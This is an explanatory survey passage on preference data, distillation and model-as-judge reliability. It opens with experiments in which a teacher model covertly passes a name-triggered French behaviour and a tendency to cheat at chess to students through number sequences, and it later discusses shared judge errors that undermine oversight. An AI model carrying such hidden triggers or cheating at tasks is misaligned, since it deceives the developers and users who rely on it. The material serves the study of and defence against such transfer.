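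*Beyond Owls* shows that a teacher model can pass on more than simple preferences to its students, at least under favourable conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The students answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never otherwise. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model and at most 7 per cent for students of teachers without that tendency.

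For both results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, not just from the tokens it wrote. In the French experiment, the researchers also kept only the half of the sequences that were most typical of the teacher. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 50 times as many, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17 per cent. All the students used low-rank training. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer is possible, and do not estimate how common it is in commercial training.

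A company that collects text from a rival's chatbot has less reason to worry, because it has neither the same starting model nor the teacher's probabilities. A laboratory that merges its own specialists by distillation, as DeepSeek does, uses the full probabilities, and its specialists and student may well share a starting model. But it probably trains far more of the weights than LoRA does, and no published experiment has tested that combination at such a scale.

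Outcomes also vary for reasons researchers don't yet understand. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in every new task tested, but when the task was to summarise news stories, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's trait itself, so a test for the exact trait could miss the change.

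The defence paper also describes a method for finding and blocking such transfer without harming the student's performance on the task. Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler precautions of recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

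## Experiments comparing AI preference labels with human ones

A model can write both answers in a preference pair and choose the label. Whether this data is as good as human data depends on how the developer makes the pairs and what kinds of mistakes the labels contain.

### What DPO does with a pair

Many of the experiments train on pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

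loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a constant that the developer sets.

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Suppose the chosen answer explains the low ferritin result and the rejected one only says that levels vary. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the bracket becomes 5. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47. The weight on this pair's gradient also falls by about a quarter, so the model learns less and less from pairs it already fits.

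The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also fall to 0.47 if the chosen answer's log-probability dropped by 5 and the rejected answer's by 10. DPO can therefore make the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops by more.

A wrong label changes the model as much as a right one, but in the opposite direction. If 30 per cent of the labels on similar pairs are wrong at random, the model still changes in the right direction at the start of training, but only 40 per cent as much as it would with correct labels. If every label on those pairs is wrong, the model learns the opposite of what the developer intended.

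### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic's 2022 experiment began with a model trained on human labels to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Suppose a user asks this model, "My mother refuses to take her iron tablets. How can I hide them in her food?" The model might suggest crushing them into yoghurt.

In the critique-and-revise stage, the developer adds an instruction for the model to identify what is harmful or unethical about its answer. The model might write that the answer helps someone medicate an adult without her consent, and that crushing some tablets is unsafe. The developer then tells the model to rewrite the answer. In the new version, the model declines to help hide the tablets, suggests asking the mother why she refuses them, and mentions that a pharmacist may be able to offer a liquid. The developer repeats the critique and revision with another principle, drawn at random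 from a list of 16.

Anthropic had a model critique and revise its response four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. Anthropic then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions raised the harmlessness score further but lowered the helpfulness score. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them made little difference to the revisions.

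In the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Answer A might be a flat refusal, while answer B explains the objection and suggests asking a pharmacist. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label is a graded score, such as 0.8 in favour of B, based on the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning.

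When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, the probability it assigned to each answer was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Anthropic used these probabilities as labels and got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the reward model's scores for the two answers, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of only 0.41. When trained too long, the model also told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

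The reward model was trained on AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants in conversation and rated those trained with AI harmlessness labels as less harmful than those trained with human ones, at a similar level of helpfulness.

This comparison was somewhat biased against the human labels. Anthropic had collected them earlier, when it asked workers to choose the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. For the new test, it told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection if both answers were equally harmless. The test therefore penalised the evasiveness that the assistant had learned from the human labels. Collecting human labels again under the new instruction would have separated the effect of the labeller from that of the instruction.

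*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to OpenAI's much longer specification of how its models should behave. An attacker model tries to make a defender model break a set of 8 to 13 rules. When the attacker succeeds, the rule-breaking answer becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair, and the model to be trained writes the chosen answer while given the rules. Training on 277 to 720 pairs for each set of rules raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.83 to 0.92 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B. A model judge gave these scores, and the researchers did not train a version on human labels for comparison.

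### Other ways to make pairs

UltraFeedback, a dataset that Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, popularised a simpler method, in which several models answer each prompt and a strong model scores the answers. The Allen Institute used a version of this method for Tülu 3. Models such as Llama 3.1 70B answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. The scoring cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025).

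A developer can also draw many answers from a single model and pair the best with the worst, or with another chosen at random. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that drawing more answers has a cost as well as a benefit. If the labeller always identifies the best of N answers, the chance that it comes from the middle fifth of the quality range is

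0.6^N − 0.4^N

This is 20 per cent for two answers but only 1.6 per cent for eight. A larger N produces clearer contrasts, but the reward model is then trained on few average answers and learns little about how to rank them. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are cheap and pairs plentiful. Their analysis assumes a labeller that makes no mistakes. With a real judge, a larger N also makes it more likely that the top-scoring answer is one the judge overrates.

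In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues used one model as both writer and judge. According to *Self-Judge* (2024), the model scores its own answers numerically, the developer forms pairs from the scored answers and trains the model on them with DPO, and the improved model starts the next round. The judge may improve along with the writer, but any error in its scores affects the next model, which is also the next judge.

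### AI and human labels on the same pairs

The most direct comparison is dated, but its design is still useful. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs of responses that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning. The pairs and the training method were the same, so any difference came from the labels. Human evaluators then ranked the outputs without knowing their source.

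To make the AI labels, the team had PaLM 2 reason about each pair of answers before choosing one. PaLM 2 tended to favour one position, so the team showed it each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the two results. The table gives the share of comparisons in which evaluators preferred the first model named.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against fine-tuning alone | 71% | 63% |
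| Human labels against fine-tuning alone | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Small judge's labels against fine-tuning alone | 68% | Not tested |
| Small judge's direct scores against fine-tuning alone | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between human labels and the large judge's labels was statistically significant. On a third task, answering potentially harmful questions, evaluators rated 88 per cent of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76 per cent after training on human labels and 64 per cent after fine-tuning alone. The team used equal numbers of AI and human labels, although it estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

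The small judge, which was the same size as the model being trained, agreed with people on summaries only 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the large judge. Surprisingly, evaluators still preferred the model trained on its labels to the fine-tuned baseline 68 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 per cent for the large judge. Training can evidently work well with poor labels if their errors are mostly random. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of the summaries probably helped, because it cancels much of the position bias.

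In the last row, the small judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the judge was exactly the same model that training started from, so the gain did not depend on a stronger model.

Lee and colleagues also combined human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone. All the models were small by current standards, and the tasks did not include mathematics, programming or long answers that are hard to check. A model judge that is reliable on summaries of Reddit posts may be much less reliable on these tasks.

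### Feedback or a stronger teacher

In early 2024, developers trained many open models first on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the improvement in the second step came from the preferences or from switching to GPT-4, a better model.

"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compared training on AI preferences with fine-tuning alone. Several base models were fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then trained with DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 choosing between two answers. This generally raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points, compared with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, with no preference training,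 did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning answers and the preferences, the preference training added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

A simulation with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, suggests why. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on labeled pairs of its own answers improved the student, but it did not catch up with a student that imitated the teacher, because the judge could choose only between the student's answers, which included almost none of the best ones.

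GPT-4 labelled the pairs and also graded the final models, using the same instructions. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, which makes the result more striking. But a model that imitates GPT-4 also picks up its style, and model judges can favour their own writing. No people compared the models, so it is hard to know how much each effect mattered.

Sharma and colleagues' objection applies only partly to Lee and colleagues' results. Lee and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning on the large judge's own summaries would have worked as well as using its labels, and it might have. But their comparison of human and AI labels is still valid, and the model that learned from its own scores had no stronger model to imitate. Laboratories with the strongest models have none to imitate either, so the objection matters more to developers who can train on the outputs of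 another developer's stronger model.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues found that preference pairs can improve a student model even when both answers come from models no better than the student. They call this delta learning because the student learns from the difference between the answers. They trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model after its fine-tuning stage. They labelled the pairs by model size, as the Olmo team later did. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

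| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labels from GPT-4o | Mixed | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Mixed | 63.0 |

GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on 19.5 per cent of the pairs, but using its labels instead made little difference to the average. The source of the labels seems to matter less than whether they are mostly right. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter model's answers with worse ones produced data that worked as well as data made with 70-billion-parameter models and a GPT-4o judge.

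A deliberately artificial experiment shows how preference training can push a model beyond its examples. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers in a pair had three headings, the number hardly changed. The model had learned to add headings but not to stop at three. The same could happen with any quality that a judge slightly overvalues, such as length.

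The researchers also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier in which each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle to the true direction. Suppose the better teacher's alignment with the true direction is 0.3 and the worse teacher's is 0.1. The difference between them still has a component of 0.2 towards the true direction, even if the student's alignment is already 0.8. The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors, which rarely line up with the student's in a space with many dimensions. Moderate training therefore improves the student, but too much makes it copy the teachers' errors.

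Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between the paired models' answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than it was before training. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers, and the researchers suspect this did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own.

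These gains also qualify Sharma and colleagues' conclusion, because preference training can still help after good fine-tuning. Tülu's fine-tuning data already included answers from people and GPT-4o, yet preference training added about six points. The two results do not contradict each other, since the benchmarks and base models were different.

### Noise and bias in the labels

Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. This idea also appears in more formal work. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human score as the true score plus a random error that averages zero.

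An invented example shows what follows if the rule is true. A developer has 1,000 human labels, each with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and 100,000 labels from a model judge. In a tenth of the pairs, the correct answer explains that a blood test result is abnormal and the wrong one reassures the patient. The judge always prefers the reassuring answer in these pairs and is right on all the others, so it is 90 per cent accurate, while the human labels are 70 per cent accurate.

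| | Human labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | About 630 of 900 right | 90,000 of 90,000 right |
| Blood-test pairs | About 70 of 100 right | 0 of 10,000 right |
| What a reward model learns about blood tests | Prefer the correct answer | Prefer the reassuring answer |

The chance that at least half of the 100 human labels on blood tests are wrong is less than 1 in 40,000. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 70 per cent majority into a score difference of about 0.85 in favour of the correct answer. The judge's labels train the reward model to score the wrong answer higher, and a million more would only reinforce this. Reinforcement learning would then steer the policy towards reassuring patients whose results are abnormal. Adding the human labels to the judge's hardly helps, because only 70 of the combined 10,100 labels on blood tests would be right.

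But the human labels do better here only because the example has two kinds of pair. Suppose the pairs fall into 1,000 equally common kinds and nothing learned about one kind helps with another. People then supply one label for each kind, and the reward model gets about 300 kinds wrong. If an AI judge supplies 100 labels for each kind and is consistently wrong about one, the reward model gets only that one wrong. Real pairs fall between these two cases, since what the model learns about one blood test helps with others. A large set of AI labels can therefore give better results on average and still fail badly on a particular subject.

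The rule is only partly true. Human errors are random only to the extent that people make different mistakes, and people who have the same instructions or lack the same knowledge may well make the same one. Anthropic's early labels favoured evasive answers, a bias that more labels under the same instruction would not have removed. Sharma and colleagues also cite evidence that people tend to prefer longer answers.

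AI labels are also not always consistent. PaLM 2's choices depended partly on the order of the answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared two ways of asking for a judgement, rating each answer separately and ranking the two directly. The two methods disagreed on 60 per cent of comparisons, for both people and models. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that a model's separate scores matched human preferences more often than its direct choices did, the opposite of the result that Gu and colleagues cite. A developer who changes the form of the question can get different labels, even if the judge gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt.

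### Dividing the work between people and models

If a model judges most pairs correctly but is unreliable on a few, a developer can pay people to label only those few. Lambert cites 2025 work by Miranda and colleagues as evidence that, on broad tests that include reasoning, the best results come from having people label the hard pairs and a model label most of the rest.

An example with invented figures shows why this mixture can beat either source alone. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are hard, and a judge is right on 95 per cent of the easy pairs and 60 per cent of the hard ones, while people are right on 85 per cent of both. The judge alone is then right 88 per cent of the time and people alone 85 per cent. Sending only the hard pairs to people raises accuracy to 93 per cent, with a fifth as many human labels as if people labelled every pair. The difficulty is finding the hard pairs. The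 judge's uncertainty is a natural guide, but it could miss cases like the blood-test example, where the judge was always wrong and might have been entirely confident. Lambert adds that no study has mapped the best balance across all kinds of task.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI used a model's mistakes to decide where to apply human judgement. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs, many labelled by models, and looked for the ones worth keeping. People checked a small set under a strict protocol, and a reward model trained on AI labels then predicted the human labels. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the system fetched eight similar pairs for labelling. It fetched fewer when the reward model was right and confident. A group of language models labelled the fetched pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the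 prompt as examples.

After eight rounds covering about a million pairs, the team filtered the remaining millions automatically, keeping about 26 million pairs in all. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

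The team tested the parts of the process in its first round. Having language models filter the pairs without human examples raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 when people did the filtering. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added a further 0.9 points. In an early version of the dataset, 12 million extra unfiltered pairs brought no improvement.

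A further test showed that much of people's apparently large advantage in these figures came from checking the answers with tools. The test started from a reward model that scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when people also had notes from a language model on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 under the full protocol, which allowed search engines and other language models and required fact-checking. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for other reasons, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided people may be noise. A model with the same tools might have gained some of the advantage too, but Liu and colleagues did not test that in this comparison.

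Another mixed design uses human judgements during scoring. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people compare two reference answers to each prompt and describe any private information an answer leaks or useful information it leaves out. A model judge then uses these comments when it compares new answers to the same prompt. The judge has this guidance only for prompts that people have already annotated.

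### Correcting a biased judge

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, offer a way to use a small human-labelled set without letting the AI labels swamp it. The judge also labels every pair in the human set, and the difference between the two sets of labels gives an estimate of its bias. For DPO, the corrected loss is

average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average over the human-labelled pairs of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the person's label)

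The two sets may contain answers from different models, and the weight w adjusts for this. If an answer pair is twice as likely in the AI-labelled set as in the human-labelled one, it counts double.

In the blood-test example, the judge never prefers the correct answer, while people prefer it in about 70 of the 100 pairs they labelled. The judge's estimated bias is therefore −70 percentage points, and subtracting that from its rate of zero gives a corrected preference of 70 per cent. The correction stops the judge's 10,000 wrong labels from deciding the outcome, as they did when the developer combined the two sets of labels.

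The correction removes bias but adds noise from the small human set, so its value depends on how often the judge disagrees with people. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers, and the true figure is near 50 per cent. A sample of 1,000 human labels gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 5 per cent of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which would otherwise take roughly 5,000 human labels. If they disagree on 30 per cent, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is no better than using the 1,000 human labels alone.

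The method also treats the human labels as correct. If people share a bias, such as a preference for evasive refusals, the correction will restore it even where the judge was right. Xia and colleagues report that their methods did better than simply mixing the labels in tests on film-review sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, and came close to training on only clean labels. But where human labels were unavailable, they used a model's labels instead. Those tests show that the method can correct one model towards another, not that it recovers what people prefer.

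## How often model judges agree with people and with correct answers

The more often a model judge agrees with people, the more human labelling it can save. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the result that led many developers to accept model judges. Six chatbots, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 two-turn MT-Bench questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the pairs in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. The table shows how often two randomly chosen judges of each kind agreed on first-turn answers.

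| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% |

A model judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Suppose each person independently picks the majority's choice on 90 per cent of pairs of answers. Two people would then agree on 82 per cent of the pairs, while a judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with each person on 90 per cent.

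Leaving out ties removed about a third of the votes, probably those on the hardest pairs. Many of the remaining pairs were easy because the chatbots differed greatly in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time when two chatbots had similar win rates, and nearly 100 per cent of the time when one was far better. In reinforcement learning, a judge compares answers from a single policy, which are often close in quality, so the 70 per cent figure is more relevant.

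*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports a similar figure for a newer judge, GPT-4.1. When the model and a human voter both chose a winner, they agreed 2,298 times and disagreed 1,102 times, an agreement rate of 68 per cent.

When people's votes differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgements. People called these judgements reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their votes in 34 per cent. The judgements may have included points that people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

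### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who mark at random will still agree on some answers. Cohen's kappa, introduced by Jacob Cohen in 1960, measures agreement beyond that level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each pass half of a set of answers. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50 per cent. If they agree on 80 per cent, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.6. If each passes about 82 per cent of the answers, chance agreement rises to 70 per cent, and the same 80 per cent agreement gives a κ of 0.33. In this second case, a model that passed every answer would agree with the person about 82 per cent of the time but have a κ of 0.

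*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, gives a real example:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agree on 88.3 per cent of answers. Chance agreement is 55.3 per cent, so κ is 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two human raters. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejects an answer that people accept, a bias that neither the agreement rate nor κ measures. The judge sometimes rejects a correct answer that is less specific than the official one, so it puts the system's accuracy at 62 per cent, while people put it at 72 per cent.

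### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest recent test of judges comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks:

- 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, with human votes as the standard.
- 350 pairs from JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively right and the other wrong.
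- 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models in which each pair has a preferred and a rejected answer.

They compared the verdicts with the labels, repeated many judgements three to five times to measure consistency, and swapped the order of the answers to measure bias. This took 118 runs and about 541,000 judgements.

On MT-Bench, the judges chose the same winner as people 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but their κ values were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, but chance explains less than half of it. When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50 per cent and κ is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so the gap should equal the share of pairs on which the judge and the label disagree.

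| Benchmark | Average agreement | Gap expected from chance | Average gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

The figures nearly match on the two benchmarks whose labels include no ties. On MT-Bench, the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while κ appears to include them. A judge that rarely calls a tie gets most of those pairs wrong. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, GPT-4.1 called only 4.25 per cent of single-turn comparisons ties.

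The low κ values on MT-Bench also reflect disagreement among people. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 63 per cent of the time on first-turn answers and 67 per cent on second-turn ones. If chance agreement is a third, those figures correspond to κ values of about 0.45 and 0.5. Many of the judges in 2026 had reached that level, so MT-Bench is now of little use for ranking them.

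The next table gives κ for some of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for one position is from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) | 0.004 |
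| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 (14) | 0.58 (12) | 0.82 (13) | 0.125 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.62 (21) | 0.192 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and Minimax M2.7 ranked 12 places higher. This is partly because the MT-Bench scores are close together. Neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, while the sampling error in each score is roughly 0.014. The benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge can agree with people's preferences without being able to find a mistake in a proof.

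Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on repeated runs, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias, choosing one position about 69 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and the second-strongest bias. High consistency is unsurprising because Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature zero, which makes a model nearly always pick its most probable token. It also doesn't show that a judge is useful, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent whatever the quality of the answers.

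Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict more often on the hard pairs in JudgeBench, where the median rate was 17 per cent, than on MT-Bench, where it was 9 per cent. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B was 8 per cent on MT-Bench and 25 per cent on JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 4 to 2 per cent.

For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in answer length was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues conclude that the preference for long answers has become much weaker since 2023, at least with the single prompt they used. But their measure doesn't separate length from quality. If the longer answer is often better, a good judge should show a positive correlation. They also switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer, and those models may judge better in ordinary use.

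### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Human votes are a poor standard when people can't easily tell which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, pairing one right answer with one wrong answer. Since the same model wrote both, a judge gets little help from differences in style.

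Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. It earned a point only if it preferred the right answer at least once and never preferred the wrong one. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25 per cent, while one that chose at random once and kept that answer would score 50.

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 51 per cent with a simple prompt and 57 per cent when it first wrote its own answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 71 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 81 per cent at its highest. In Norman and colleagues' tests, which showed each pair in only one order and left out ties, GPT-4o was right on 67 per cent of the pairs, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right on about 96 per cent. JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so some of its questions may have been in the newer models' training data.

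In Tan and colleagues' tests, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at answering the same questions. GPT-4o solved 55 per cent of the questions and judged 57 per cent of the pairs of answers correctly. The gap was larger within individual subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75 per cent of pairs correctly and solved 59 per cent of questions, while in programming it judged 60 per cent correctly and solved 74 per cent.

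Models also seem to have particular trouble recognising their own mistakes. On a new set of pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64 to 45 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57 to 54. This is a concern for recipes such as those of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, in which the policy judges its own answers.

### What a reference answer repairs

A judge can misgrade answers even to a problem it can solve, because the answers mislead it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge two answers to each of ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgements. That number fell to 6 when GPT-4 began each judgement by solving the problem, and to 3 when it graded against a solution it had written earlier without seeing the answers.

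This remedy depends on the model's solution being right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. They corrected these and added 160 business and finance questions, which professionals had written along with the reference answers. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of the models served as judges.

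GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, using its own solution as the reference. It reached a κ of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly. It got about a third of the finance questions wrong.

References written by people improved every judge. With one, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference:

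| Reference given to the judge | κ with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by experts | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A checked model answer produced about two-thirds as much improvement as a human-written one. However, writing and checking the references took about an hour for each finance question and its answer. References are also less useful for requests with many good answers, such as a travel blog post.

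### Medicine and law

Researchers now use model judges widely in medicine, where expert time is expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the studies that compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

These results are hard to combine into a single figure because the studies used different measures. Some report κ and others a correlation, which can be perfect even when the judge scores every clinical note one point higher than a doctor does. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study in which the judge failed.

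A fair test of a model judge has to allow for disagreement among experts. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, does this by having several reviewers grade the same solutions without knowing who or what wrote them. The judge passes if its grades match the task creator's at least as closely as half the reviewers' grades do. This test uses only 45 solutions, so it is better suited to rejecting a poor judge than to ranking good ones.

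*Magis-Bench* (2026) instead compares judges with one another. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 used official rubrics to grade 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian exams for judicial posts. Their rankings of the models were almost identical (Kendall's W was 0.984, where 1 means complete agreement), but all four could still be wrong about the same answers.

### Shared mistakes

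Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models tend to make the same mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as κ. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, so CAPA counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses each model's probabilities for all the options instead of only its top choice.

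Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure the true accuracy of the models that wrote the answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent.

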